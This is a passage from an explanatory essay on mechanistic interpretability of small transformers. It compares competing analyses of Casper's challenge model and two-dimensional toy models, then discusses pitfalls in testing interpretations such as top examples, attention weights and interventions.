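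The AND gate allows three kinds of swap. Each row of the table adds one to those above it.

| Claim | Swap | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Only two directions matter | Take the other 126 coordinates from random pairs | 97.1% |
| Only the side of each threshold matters | Take each of the two values from a pair on the same side | 94.1% |
| One value below its threshold is enough for a 0 | If one value is below its threshold, take the other from any pair | 94.1% |

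Heimersheim and Hobbhahn compare these scores with the model's accuracy of 98.6 per cent and call a loss of about 4 points strong support. However, 98.6 per cent may be the wrong baseline. They label the scores as accuracy on Casper's rule, but their summary describes them as agreement with the unaltered model, which would start at 100 per cent. Another score in the same table is 99.3 per cent, above the supposed maximum, which also suggests that the scores measure agreement. The loss would then be about 6 points. The AND gate is still a good approximation, but about 3 of those points disappear with the second swap, so the distance from the threshold matters as well as the side.

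They also added random vectors to the MLP input. The two lines still predicted the label when the added vectors were small, but not when they were large. One would expect this if the MLP only approximates an AND gate over the inputs it normally receives.

The scrubbing test doesn't measure whether attention matters, because it starts from the full model's MLP inputs, which the heads produced with their attention varying as usual. Redwood Research also warn that a false hypothesis can pass the test, for instance when the feature it names is closely correlated with the one the model uses. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) used artificial examples with known answers and found that a false hypothesis can also pass when the swaps make the model better on some inputs and worse on others, leaving the average unchanged. A map of the pairs whose label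 changed would show whether that happened here.

### Neurons that paint rows

Goldstein's first reaction to this solution was that it had missed something and might even be mostly wrong. In *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, Goldstein mapped each neuron's contribution to the logit of 1 minus the logit of 0 over the whole grid. Four of these maps have a clear pattern along the rows:

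| Neuron | What it does in the rows where it is active |
|---|---|
| 78 | Favours 1 along the whole row |
| 632 | Favours 1 on some right-hand part |
| 397 | Favours 0 on some left-hand part |
| 877 | Favours 0 on some right-hand part |

Goldstein suggests that the model builds each row of its answer by combining a few such contributions. Row 16, for example, should be 1 from $y=2$ to $y=48$ and 0 elsewhere. A neuron like 78 can push the output towards 1 along the whole row, while stronger contributions from neurons like 397 and 877 override it at the two ends.

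A neuron must have a pre-activation of roughly $y-c(x)$ or $c(x)-y$ to place a cutoff in row $x$, where $c(x)$ is the cutoff for that row. In row 30 the cutoff is 20.5. A neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(y-20.5)$ is active from $y=21$ and can push the output towards 1 there, and one that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(20.5-y)$ is active up to $y=20$ and can push the output towards 0.

When Goldstein kept only the four neurons in the table and set the other 1,020, the bypass and the output bias to zero, the labels matched the full model's on 98.7 per cent of pairs. This is closer agreement than the AND gate achieved, but Goldstein chose the four deliberately from about 45 billion possible sets, so some of the agreement could come from the choice. The other neurons with large contributions mostly belong to the same four types, which makes this less of a concern. A small fifth group favours 1 on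 the left, where Goldstein would have expected it to favour 0, and its purpose is unclear. The four neurons alone do poorly on rows with two cutoffs.

The cutoffs are harder to explain. Neuron 877 should switch on near the line $x+y=133$, so the contributions of $x$ and $y$ to its pre-activation should have a roughly constant sum along that line. Goldstein plotted this sum using average attention, and it was flatter than the contribution from $x$ alone. But Casper had already published the rule, and Goldstein used it to choose which rows to look at. The post raises the possibility of overfitting.

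### Is the attention idle?

The two analyses disagree most directly about attention. Goldstein repeated the experiment that fixed the attention weights at their averages, but let some heads vary.

| Heads whose attention still varies | Labels that match the full model |
|---|---|
| None | 92.9% |
| Head 2 | 97.1% |
| Head 4 | 95.4% |
| Any one of the other six | 92.9–93.3% |
| Heads 2 and 4 | 98.9% |

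So most of what the model loses when its attention is fixed depends on two of the eight heads. The loss is larger than it might seem from the 92.9 per cent figure, because fixing all the heads raises the number of wrong labels, measured against Casper's rule, from about 180 to about 930.

Goldstein thinks heads 2 and 4, and head 2 in particular, help to carry $y$. The part of the attention logit that depends on position is higher for $y$ in head 2 and higher for $x$ in the other seven heads. In heads 2 and 4 the attention logit also tends to rise with the number, while in the other heads it is more jagged. A larger $y$ would therefore attract more attention, and the amount of attention would give the MLP a rough measure of its size. In the maps of the model's labels, fixing all eight heads broke up the stretches of a single label within a row, and freeing heads 2 and 4 restored most of them.

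The results from a linear probe, a classifier trained to read one quantity off a model's activations, fit the same explanation. From the MLP input, the probe recovered $x$ every time but $y$ only 78 per cent of the time. Goldstein found 100 per cent suspiciously high but found no mistake in the code. A probe measures what a linear readout can recover, which isn't always what the MLP uses. Reading 30 as 31 counts as an error for the probe, but it makes the model's label wrong only if a cutoff lies between the two numbers.

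Heimersheim and Hobbhahn suggested that the varying attention only perturbs the MLP inputs and that the model memorised the perturbed versions. They predicted that the pairs mislabelled under fixed attention would lie close to one of the two thresholds, and a plot showed that they did. Goldstein's account predicts much the same, because a slightly wrong $y$ changes the label only near a threshold. The head-by-head results make it hard to argue that the varying attention does nothing useful in this model. They leave open Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's other claim, that a model trained with fixed attention could do the task almost as well.

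### One computation or two?

The AND gate and the painted rows are more similar than they appear. Suppose the list $a'(y)$ rises steadily with $y$. Then $\alpha\cdot z$ passes its threshold once $y$ exceeds some cutoff that depends on $x$. If the matching list for $\beta$ falls steadily, $\beta\cdot z$ stays above its threshold only up to a second cutoff. The AND gate then labels a pair 1 when $y$ lies between the two cutoffs for its row. A row can therefore have a single label, change once, or go from 0 to 1 and back to 0.

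The AND gate can't produce a row that goes from 1 to 0 and back to 1. Casper's rule has nine of these rows, such as row 44, which is 0 only from $y=64$ to $y=93$. With the best pair of cutoffs in every row, the AND gate would still match the rule on all but 41 of the 12,769 pairs, or 99.7 per cent. The real lists are much less regular than this. Still, a model can be both an AND gate in the two directions its neurons read and a set of row rules in the neurons themselves.

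The two analyses also disagree less about memorising than their wording suggests. Goldstein calls the row rules an "interesting, coherent internal algorithm", but the rules don't involve raising $x$ to a power or taking a remainder. The model has a separate embedding for each $x$, so it can store each row's pattern without any formula. In a comment under the post, Goldstein suggests that the model may have learned the row rules and still find the cutoffs by interpolation.

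For a hackathon in July 2023, Goldstein set the weights of a small transformer by hand to follow the row rules. With two heads and 26 neurons, it labelled every pair correctly once Goldstein added a distinction missing from the original hypothesis. This shows that rules of this kind can do the task, but Casper's model may do it differently. A linear classifier on the handmade model's MLP inputs predicted 75.5 per cent of its labels, compared with 85.2 per cent for Casper's model. Changing how the weights combined $x$ and $y$ raised the handmade model's figure to 84.0 per cent, and Goldstein ended up slightly less confident.

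One network can have several valid explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. In one network, several subsets of neurons could each compute XOR perfectly (XOR is true when exactly one of two inputs is true), and a single subset could have several valid interpretations. The two analyses of the transformer also used different ablations. Goldstein zeroed neurons, while Heimersheim and Hobbhahn resampled directions. In language models, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that zeroing and resampling led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons. Goldstein worried that if the row rules are right and the earlier solution is wrong, causal scrubbing has failed as a check. But the scrubbing tested only the AND gate, which can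 be right even if the claim about attention is wrong.

### Casper's verdict and the errors near the curves

After the first analysis, Casper declared the challenge solved, "just with an asterisk" because the analysis explained the model without recovering the rule. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn didn't regard this as a failure, since they wanted to know what the model does and the model doesn't follow the rule. Casper partly agreed, and took the result as evidence against the idea that neural networks internally run neat programs that researchers can extract. He also argued that even an excellent account of how a model works may teach us little about the subject it was trained on.

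That seems right for this model, but it is weak evidence about networks in general. Casper's rule is arbitrary, and a list of values for each number is enough to approximate it closely. Nanda and colleagues' addition model has a similar architecture, but it learned a compact method that works on unseen pairs.

Casper still wondered why the model handles the irregular horizontal stripes very well, though they come from the oddest part of the rule, but makes its mistakes near the curved boundaries. He found Goldstein's analysis compelling in structure and thought it came a little closer to an answer. Goldstein found no errors in rows with a single label, some in rows with one cutoff and more in rows with two. Whether a row has a single label depends only on $x$, which the heads pass on accurately, and the training data included about 56 examples from each row. Placing a cutoff also requires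 an accurate $y$.

Incomplete training data must account for some of the errors. The 113 rows contain 90 cutoffs, so there are about two errors per cutoff. With half the pairs in training, the nearest training examples on either side of a cutoff have, on average, two unseen pairs between them. A model that always put the cutoff in the middle of that gap would get about two thirds of a pair wrong per cutoff, or about 60 pairs in all. The actual number is three times as high, so Goldstein's explanation, that the model doesn't represent $y$ precisely enough, may account for others. Goldstein tested this by adding noise to $y$ in the handmade transformer. The errors appeared near the boundaries, though not always in the same places as in Casper's model. The experiment is weak support for the explanation because almost any noise in $y$ would cause errors near the boundaries.

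### Experiments that would separate the accounts

A more selective swap could settle the dispute over attention. For example, the pair (40, 60) has label 0 because the cutoff in row 40 lies between 64 and 65. The test would give heads 2 and 4 the attention weights they have on (40, 90) and leave everything else unchanged. If those weights carry the size of $y$, the MLP should receive a signal that $y$ is larger than 60, and the predicted label should tend to change to 1. Weights from (40, 30) should push the prediction the other way. Over many rows, the cutoffs should shift in a consistent direction that depends on whether the weights come from a larger or smaller $y$. If the variation in the weights is only noise that the model has memorised, the swaps would still cause errors, but in no consistent direction.

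Finding out whether such a model learns a curve or a separate cutoff for each row would require training new models. Goldstein proposed training for longer, or on all the pairs, to see whether the irregular lists become smooth. Leaving out chosen pairs would distinguish the two possibilities more clearly. For example, one could train on every row but remove the pairs in row 40 with $y$ from 50 to 99. A model that has learned the curve $x^2=200\sqrt y$ from the other rows should still change its answer at 65. If it stores each cutoff separately, the change could come anywhere in the gap.

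## What can be seen when the whole model fits in two or three dimensions?

Both analyses of Casper's model had to work from a selection of its directions or neurons. If the residual stream has only two dimensions, no selection is needed. Every MLP input can be plotted exactly as a point on the page, and so can every query and key if the head also has size 2. Groups that overlap in these plots also overlap in the model's own space. Mahajne and Moldwin built their transformer this way so that they could draw every step of its computation.

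### Finding the last even number

The model reads sequences made up of the numbers 0 to 10 and a plus sign. After a plus, the next token is always the most recent even number, so "5 3 8 7 +" continues with 8. Everywhere else the next token is random, with a 30 per cent chance of a plus and about 6 per cent for each number. The model has 32 ReLU neurons and no LayerNorm, and trained in 10 to 15 minutes on a laptop. Its top prediction after a plus was wrong about 90 per cent of the time at first and almost never at the end. This error rate stayed flat for the first 7,500 of the 20,000 steps even though the loss was falling, because the model first learned how common each token is.

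In the plot of token embeddings, the even numbers are spaced out at the top, the odd numbers are bunched together in the centre, and the plus is far from both. The odd numbers can share almost the same point because the model never has to retrieve one of them. The position vectors run in order from position 0 at the bottom to position 7 at the top.

Mahajne and Moldwin then plot the queries and keys for every token at every position on the same axes. The queries from the plus form a narrow line of their own. Keys from even numbers lie towards that line and keys from odd numbers lie far away, and for each even number the keys from later positions are the closest. The attention logit is a dot product and not a distance, so its contours for one query $q$ are straight parallel lines. If the key comes from token $b$ at position $j$, then

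$$\sqrt2\,s=\underbrace{q\cdot W_K x_b}_{g(b)}+\underbrace{q\cdot W_K p_j}_{r(j)}$$

where $x_b$ is the token's embedding and $p_j$ is the position vector. To rank the most recent even number first, the head has to satisfy two conditions. An even number's $g$ must exceed an odd number's by more than $r$ can gain between the first position and the last, or a recent 9 would outrank an old 4. And the $g$ values of any two even numbers must differ by less than $r$ gains in one step, or an older 4 could outrank a newer 6. But the model also has to keep 4 and 6 apart in order to output the right one. In a plane, this leaves essentially one direction for the even numbers to spread out in, the one that doesn't change their logits for a plus.

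The tables of query-key products support the first condition, because even keys score consistently higher than odd ones. The second condition is harder to judge by eye. Mahajne and Moldwin trace the sequence "4 1 + 4 6 9 5 +", which includes the difficult case of two adjacent even numbers. The last plus attends mainly to the 6.

### A map of every possible output

The rest of the model turns a point in the plane into 12 probabilities. Besides the probability maps described earlier, Mahajne and Moldwin map the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. Six zones in the lower half of the plane, one for each even number, have entropy close to zero. In the upper half, the entropy is high and the plus is the most probable token. The model should behave this way where the next token is random. The best possible prediction there has an entropy of 2.29 nats, close to the maximum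 of 2.48 for 12 tokens.

Before attention adds anything, the plus embeddings are in the lower half and the numbers are mostly in the upper half. Attention then moves each plus into a zone by adding the value vector of the last even number. In the example, the first plus ends up in the zone for 4 and the last plus in the zone for 6.

The maps cover every sequence, because every MLP input lies in the plane. Tracing one sequence shows only where eight of these inputs land. A more complete check would plot every case in which a plus at position $i$ gives all its attention to an even number at an earlier position $j$. The MLP input at the plus is then the plus embedding at $i$ added to one value vector. There are 28 such pairs of positions and six even numbers, so the plot would have 168 dots. It would show whether each dot lands in the right zone and how close it is to the zone's edge, and therefore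 how much stray attention the model can tolerate.

Mahajne and Moldwin claim near-complete interpretability for the attention and embeddings, which is fair for the one model they trained. They explain the MLP less well. Their maps show which zones it produces but not how its 32 neurons produce them. One could also draw that exactly, since the boundary between off and on for each ReLU neuron is a straight line in the plane.

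### Six clusters and one query

Odonnat, Bouaziz and Cabannes (2025), in *Clustering Head*, used two-dimensional plots to watch a model during training. Their tool, which they call a visual sandbox, makes videos of the changing embeddings, attention and output regions. The model receives 12 tokens and must add the first five, modulo 2 or 3, while ignoring the other seven. In the modulo 2 version, every token is 0 or 1, so the answer is 1 when the first five tokens contain an odd number of 1s.

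The attention is simpler than usual. A normalisation step gives every combined token and position vector a length of 1, so all 24 combinations lie on a circle. There is one learned query $q$ for all inputs and no key matrix, so the points on the circle serve as the keys. The attention logit of a point is

$$s=\frac{|q|\cos\theta}{\sqrt2}$$

where $\theta$ is its angle from the query. A circle with 24 points and one arrow therefore shows every key-query pair the model can form. Points near the arrow have high logits and points opposite it have low ones. The length of the arrow matters too. For the seven irrelevant tokens to get only 1 per cent of the attention between them, it has to be at least about 3.5.

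Odonnat and colleagues describe an ideal solution, which they call a clustering head. The first five positions share one position vector, the other seven share another, and the query points towards the first group. Let $z_0$ and $z_1$ be the points for 0 and 1 in that group, at equal angles on either side of the arrow, and let $V$ be the value matrix. If $m$ of the first five tokens are 1s, the attention output is

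$$\xi=\left(1-\tfrac m5\right)Vz_0+\tfrac m5\,Vz_1$$

Since $m$ runs from 0 to 5, all 4,096 possible sequences map to six evenly spaced points on a line. The MLP then only has to label these points alternately 0 and 1. Because it normalises $\xi$ first, the points must lie in different directions from the origin for the neurons to separate them. Adding modulo 3 would require 21 clusters.

The models that Odonnat and colleagues trained were messier. In many of them, the query also attended to some irrelevant tokens, but the value matrix mapped a 0 and a 1 at those positions to nearly the same vector, so it made no difference which one was there. A plot of high and low attention logits would have wrongly suggested that the answer depended on those tokens. Other models formed more than six clusters. One of these was sensitive to the irrelevant sixth token and treated the first and fifth positions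 differently from the three between them. A few models still worked on new data even though they grouped the sequences in ways that Odonnat and colleagues call "fuzzy" and could not relate to the task.

When models trained on addition modulo 2 were trained further on addition modulo 3, only those that already had the six clusters reached 100 per cent accuracy on test data. This supports the idea that the clusters are part of how the model works, although those models may have been better in other ways too.

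### What the plots revealed about loss spikes

The loss typically fell in two stages. In one run the attention outputs had no clear structure at epoch 244 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but by epoch 260 they had formed clusters and the loss had dropped. The loss dropped again between epochs 340 and 365, as the MLP learned to label the clusters.

Sometimes the loss instead jumped briefly. With the whole model on screen, Odonnat and colleagues could see which points had moved, and they found two causes. One is normalising vectors close to the origin. Suppose a training step moves a vector from (0.01, 0) to (−0.01, 0). The step is tiny, but the normalised vector goes from (1, 0) to (−1, 0), the opposite side of the circle. Its attention logit changes sign, and a token that used to get little attention can suddenly get most of it. The researchers suggest a smoother normalisation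 that shrinks short vectors instead of stretching them to length 1.

The other cause is an attention output close to one of the MLP's boundaries. If the neurons have large weights, or many small weights that point the same way, the probabilities change steeply there, so a small movement gives a whole cluster the wrong label. *A Mechanistic Study of Transformers Training Dynamics* (2026), which uses the same task and a visual sandbox, attributes the spikes to the normalisation layers.

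### A model that memorised 25 pairs

In these two studies, someone who knows the task can recognise the solution in the plots. An attention-only transformer with three-dimensional embeddings shows that this doesn't always happen. The model reads two tokens from a vocabulary of five and has to output a third, given by a fixed table of all 25 pairs. The aim was to find out how attention stores this table without an MLP, and in particular whether the three heads divide the pairs among themselves.

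The model applies LayerNorm directly after the token embedding. In three dimensions, subtracting the mean confines a vector to a plane, and dividing by the standard deviation fixes its length, so every token lies on a circle. An input of two tokens is therefore two angles, which specify a point on a torus. The torus can be drawn as a flat square whose opposite edges join, and the 25 token pairs form a grid on it. The most probable output token depends only on the direction of the final vector. The possible directions form a sphere, which the unembedding divides into one cell per token.

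The plots of both ends of the model are simple, but the attention between them is complicated. Colouring the square by the predicted token gives regions with intricate borders. The difference between a head's two attention logits is a sum of 11 wave terms in the two angles, with nine adjustable parameters per head, so the line where a head attends equally to both tokens can take many shapes. Adding the heads' outputs overlays three of these lines. Each edge in the combined output could be traced to one head's QK matrix, but the edges didn't clearly match the borders of the predicted regions.

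The next experiment varied how much each head contributed. Accuracy was highest with the heads in their trained proportions. For pairs with a particular answer, the result changed with the random starting weights. Sometimes one head seemed responsible, sometimes two heads together, and sometimes there was no pattern. Training the heads one after another, so that each could correct the earlier ones' errors, produced a worse model than training them together. The experiments revealed no clear algorithm for the memorisation.

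The task must be part of the reason. The table has no structure, and writing down one of five answers for each of 25 pairs takes about 58 bits. Most such tables have no description much shorter than that, so no short rule could have described the model's output. By contrast, the rule "repeat the last even number" replaces a table with hundreds of millions of rows. The way the model stores the answers could still have been simple, with one head for each group of pairs, for example, but nothing in the training rewards dividing the work so neatly.

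The intricate borders may also matter less than they seem to. The model only receives the 25 points on the grid, and training doesn't directly constrain the colour anywhere else. A border that winds between two dots could follow many other paths without changing any answer. In the plus model, the zones have to accommodate many different mixtures of value vectors, so their shape matters more.

Mahajne and Moldwin could label clusters as "even", "odd" and "plus" because they had chosen a rule that uses those categories. On the torus there are no categories to look for, so a reader could see a cluster of points just as easily but wouldn't know what to call it.

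### Does a two-dimensional model learn something different?

Odonnat and colleagues acknowledge that low-dimensional embeddings make their task harder to learn, so they count a run as successful if its accuracy is above 90 per cent. Having too few dimensions can also lead the model to a different solution from the one it would find with more.

Muşat (2024), in *Clustering and Alignment*, trained a very small model to add two numbers modulo 17. Its attention is constant, so it adds the two numbers' embeddings, and an MLP classifies the sum. Two-dimensional embeddings tended to form either a circle or a grid. Because numbers on a grid are equally spaced, 3 + 5, 2 + 6 and 4 + 4, for example, all land on the same point, and the MLP can assign one region to it.

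On a circle the sums behave differently. If number $a$ lies at angle $\omega a$ on a circle of radius 1, then

$$x_a+x_b=2\cos\frac{\omega(a-b)}2\left(\cos\frac{\omega(a+b)}2,\ \sin\frac{\omega(a+b)}2\right)$$

All pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the origin, so the regions look like slices of a pizza. The lines are hard to tell apart when the factor in front is small. With $\omega=2\pi/17$, two equal numbers give a sum of length 2, but two numbers that differ by 8 give one of length 0.18. At that distance from the origin, neighbouring lines are only about 0.03 apart. A second circle with twice the frequency would solve this, because the same two numbers would give a sum of length 1.97 on it, but it would take two more dimensions. Anders's subtraction model, which has more dimensions, uses at least three frequencies.

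Muşat trained 100 models at each of four levels of weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every training step. At the best level, the models averaged about 53 per cent accuracy on unseen pairs, compared with 6 per cent for guessing. Models with circular arrangements did better than the others, with averages between 60 and 77 per cent, but were still well short of a model that has learned addition. Nanda and colleagues' 128-dimensional model did far better after training on a much smaller share of the pairs. Its architecture, modulus and training also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to width alone.

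A simulation in the same study suggests another way the plane could matter. It replaces the 17 embeddings with particles. The sums of two pairs attract each other if the pairs have the same answer and repel each other if the answers differ, with the repulsion growing stronger as the sums get closer. A third force lines up sums that have the same answer. With all three forces set to the same strength, 17 of 100 runs ended in a circle, and most of the rest formed grids with some imperfections. If crowding between sums helps produce these shapes, extra dimensions could change them by giving the sums more room.

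*Clustering and Alignment* includes models with three- and four-dimensional embeddings but doesn't properly test the difference. It shows a few examples projected onto pairs of coordinates, and some grid-like or circular structure is still recognisable. For the four-dimensional models it shows three of the six possible pairs, so what the reader sees again depends on which projections were chosen. It doesn't give these models' accuracies or establish whether they use a second frequency. Training 100 models at each width and comparing their accuracies and frequencies would answer the question fairly directly.

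Odonnat and colleagues trained wider models on sparse modular addition and report that the two stages of learning and the loss spikes also occur there. This is better evidence that two-dimensional models are useful for studying training than that wider models arrange their tokens in the same way. Even at a fixed width, the arrangement varies. The final attention patterns in Odonnat and colleagues' models resembled those produced by the random starting weights, while changing the learning rate or batch size made little difference. Mahajne and Moldwin trained with only one set of starting weights, so some details of their plots, such as the order of the six zones, might differ in another run.

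## How can you test whether a plot shows what the model computes?

Each explanation so far began with a pattern someone saw in a plot. To test one, we turn the pattern into a rule that gives a definite prediction for any input, then check the rule on inputs we haven't looked at. For the addition model, we could set aside half of the 12,769 problems before drawing the first plot. These may include problems the model saw in training, since the test only requires that the person writing the rule hasn't seen them.

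Setting inputs aside matters because a person looking for a pattern considers many features. If a feature occurs in half of all inputs, the top five inputs will all have it by chance one time in 32. Someone who considers a few dozen such features will probably find one that all five inputs share.

### A rule that fits every top example

Suppose 500 of 10,000 inputs have a high logit, and our rule predicts a high logit for 1,000 inputs, 450 of which really have one.

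| | High logit | Not high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule applies | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |
| Rule doesn't apply | 50 | 8,950 | 9,000 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The rule catches 90 per cent of the high inputs (its recall), but only 45 per cent of the inputs that fit it are high (its precision). The top 20 inputs may all fit the rule, especially if the 50 high inputs it misses are near the bottom of the high group. Those 20 give some evidence about recall but none about precision, because they can't include any of the 550 inputs that fit the rule but aren't high.

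Overall accuracy is misleading here. The rule is wrong on 600 inputs, so it is 94 per cent accurate, while a rule that never predicts a high logit would be 95 per cent accurate. But our rule is informative, because the inputs it covers are nine times as likely to have a high logit as inputs in general.

Adding the inputs with the lowest logits to the plot may not reveal the problem. If all 550 false alarms have middling logits, a plot of the 500 highest and 500 lowest inputs will show the feature in 450 of the high ones and none of the low ones, so the rule will seem to have no false alarms. A random sample of all inputs would help, but only about two in every 20 would fit the rule. Drawing 20 at random from the inputs that fit the rule is quicker, because about 11 of them won't have high logits.

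The false alarms also help to improve the rule. In the AND gate from earlier, all 1,275 grid points with a positive logit difference have $x_1>0.5$. The rule "$x_1$ is above 0.5" therefore has perfect recall, but it covers 5,000 points, so its precision is only 25.5 per cent. Every point it gets wrong has too small an $x_2$, so the rule also needs a condition on $x_2$. If the false alarms instead mostly have very low logits, the feature may push the logit up or down depending on something else in the input.

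### Top examples from BERT

Even a strong pattern among the top examples can depend on which inputs you search. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) searched about 625,000 sentences from four collections for those that most activated a given neuron in BERT's final layer. For neuron 221, the top questions from Quora were about what a song meant, the top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date, and the top sentences from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase.

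Annotators read lists of ten sentences without knowing which lists were top examples and which were random. For 80 per cent of the neuron lists, both annotators found a pattern, compared with 14 per cent of the lists of random sentences. But neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns each across the four collections, and the top sentences for randomly chosen directions contained patterns about as often as those for neurons (82 per cent).

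Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, and each collection occupies its own region, so the far end of almost any direction is likely to contain a group of similar sentences. Some directions had a more general meaning. Within a single collection, a word became steadily more or less frequent along a neuron's direction in roughly a quarter of the cases they counted. This held in all four collections in 1.9 per cent of cases, still far more than chance would produce.

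The annotated sample was small, with 25 neurons and 33 random directions, but the random directions are a control worth copying. In a small transformer, we can also plot the high and low MLP inputs for a few random directions. If those plots look just as tidy, the tidiness comes from how the MLP inputs cluster, so it isn't evidence that the neurons read the direction we chose. If we run every possible input, the plots no longer depend on a collection of texts, but we still need this control.

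### Different attention weights, same prediction

Plots of attention raise a similar problem. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied text classifiers with an attention layer, mostly built on LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text in sequence. One classifier gave much of its attention to "waste" in a negative film review. They found other weights that favoured "was" and left the prediction unchanged. Randomly shuffling the weights for this review changed the output by a median of only 0.006, on a scale from 0 to 1. They argued that we therefore can't use the original weights to identify which words were responsible.

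Different attention weights can produce the same weighted average. If three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 2, the weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) both give an average of 1, so switching between them changes nothing after the attention layer. With value vectors of length $d$, such alternatives always exist once there are more than $d+1$ tokens. They are much rarer in a small transformer with short inputs. The models that find the largest of four numbers have only four value vectors, each 32 long, so moving weight between different numbers will normally change the average, though the change may be too small to affect which answer has the highest logit.

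Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had set the weights by hand, separately for each text, after disconnecting them from the parameters that normally compute them. Setting weights this way doesn't show that a trained model would produce them across a whole dataset. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models to produce alternative weights, they found some, but less extreme ones. They also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

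They then used each set of weights in a simpler network that processes every word separately. The original weights gave an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.753 for predicting diabetes from hospital records, compared with 0.503 for the alternative weights and 0.404 for equal weights. On film reviews, the original weights scored 0.905 and the alternative ones 0.700, but on a task about anaemia the two scored almost the same. The original weights therefore usually held information about which words mattered that the alternatives lacked.

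The simplest test in "Attention is not not Explanation" was to train the classifiers with equal attention to every word. This lowered the F1 score by less than 0.01 on two news datasets, so the learned attention weights could explain very little on those datasets. The same test takes little compute for any head in a small transformer.

Later work narrowed the dispute but didn't settle it. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train alternative weights for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the method didn't produce different ones. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) removes the part of the weights that has no effect on the average. In the example with values 0, 1 and 2, both sets of weights then become (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). But the weights (1, 0, 0) become (5/6, 1/3, −1/6),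 and a negative number is hard to interpret as a share of attention.

Mondal and Jagtap (2026) note in *In Transformer We Trust?* that people still widely use attention weights for debugging. This is reasonable, because the weights record exactly how a head mixed its values. But they don't show whether a heavily weighted token caused the answer, and testing that requires changing something in the model.

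### Interventions and vectors the model never produces

A rule can predict the model's output well on unseen inputs and still be based on the wrong feature, if that feature nearly always occurs together with the one the model uses. We can test which feature matters with an intervention that changes one and leaves the other alone. When possible, it is safest to change the input, for example from 60 + 70 to 61 + 70, because every vector inside the model is then one it normally produces. But this changes everything that depends on the first number. To test a single direction or head, we have to edit vectors inside the model, and the edited vectors may be unlike any that a real input produces.

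Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with vectors that fill a disc. Let the disc have radius 1 and its centre at the origin. If we take the first coordinate of (1, 0) and the second coordinate of (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Now suppose the next layer has a neuron that computes

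$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1.5)$$

Inside the disc, $x_1+x_2$ never exceeds 1.42, so no real input activates this neuron. At (1, 1) its activation is 0.5. If the neuron then raises the logit we expected to rise, the experiment will seem to confirm our explanation, even though the neuron is inactive on real inputs. Contour plots on a grid of made-up MLP inputs can mislead in the same way.

Grant and colleagues found that three common kinds of intervention moved vectors away from their natural distribution. They stress that this doesn't make the results wrong. A shift is harmless if it is in a direction that has no effect once later weights are applied, and whether it matters depends on what the experimenter claims.

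*reward-lens* (2026), a software library, checks edited vectors with the Mahalanobis distance

$$D=\sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}$$

where $a$ is the edited vector and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the natural ones. It flags a vector when $D$ is above 2. That threshold needs care, because 128-dimensional vectors from a normal distribution typically have a $D$ of about 11. The distance also fails when the natural vectors form a ring, since the empty middle of the ring has a $D$ of zero. For a small transformer, we can simply compare an edited MLP input with the nearest real ones.

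Removing a component can cause the same problem in later components. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing a component that is irrelevant to the task may disturb later ones that are relevant, because all components share the residual stream. Preserving the model's performance required keeping more components with zero ablation than with mean ablation. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead replaces the component's output with the constant that gives the lowest loss. Zero and the mean are also constants, so this one does at least as well as either on the data used to choose it, but it may be a value the component never produces.

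Researchers also disagree about when an intervention is misleading. Makelov et al. (2023) use "illusion" in a different sense from Bolukbasi and colleagues, for edits that work partly through directions that normally stay constant. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition, so the label alone is not a reason to reject an explanation.

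### Replacing neurons with rules

Another kind of intervention replaces part of the model with the proposed rule. *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) does this for a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has ten clauses and up to five true-or-false variables, so there are at most 32 ways to assign them. The model was right on 99.76 per cent of test formulas.

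Palumbo and colleagues found that 34 of the 512 neurons in the second MLP determine the answer. All of them raise the logit for "satisfiable", and each responds to formulas that certain assignments make true. The researchers wrote two sets of rules for when each neuron is active. Under the simple rules, a neuron is active if any assignment on its list makes the formula true. The more complex rules are decision trees, which can also describe an assignment that makes a neuron less active. They then tested both sets on formulas they hadn't used to write the rules.

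| Rules | Formulas with at least one neuron wrong | Formulas where the model's answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple lists | Up to 30.9% | Up to 0.29% |
| Decision trees | Up to 18.2% | Up to 1.28% |

(These are upper limits of 95 per cent confidence intervals.) The simple rules preserve the model's answers better even though they describe its neurons worse, so someone who checked only the output would have chosen the less accurate account of how the model works.

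Palumbo and colleagues also had to amplify the replacements' outputs. They counted a neuron as active if its value was above 0.5, but set active neurons to 2 when they put the rules into the model. Without this amplification, the decision trees changed up to 24.9 per cent of answers and the simple lists up to 13.5 per cent. The rules therefore capture which neurons are active much better than how strongly they respond.

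### Compact proofs from the query-key table

Tests like these measure average performance on a sample. Gross and colleagues set a stricter standard in their study of transformers that find the largest of four numbers, using their explanation to prove a lower bound on each model's accuracy over all 16.8 million inputs. By this standard, an explanation is better if it gives a higher bound for the same amount of computation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this as a way of judging an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

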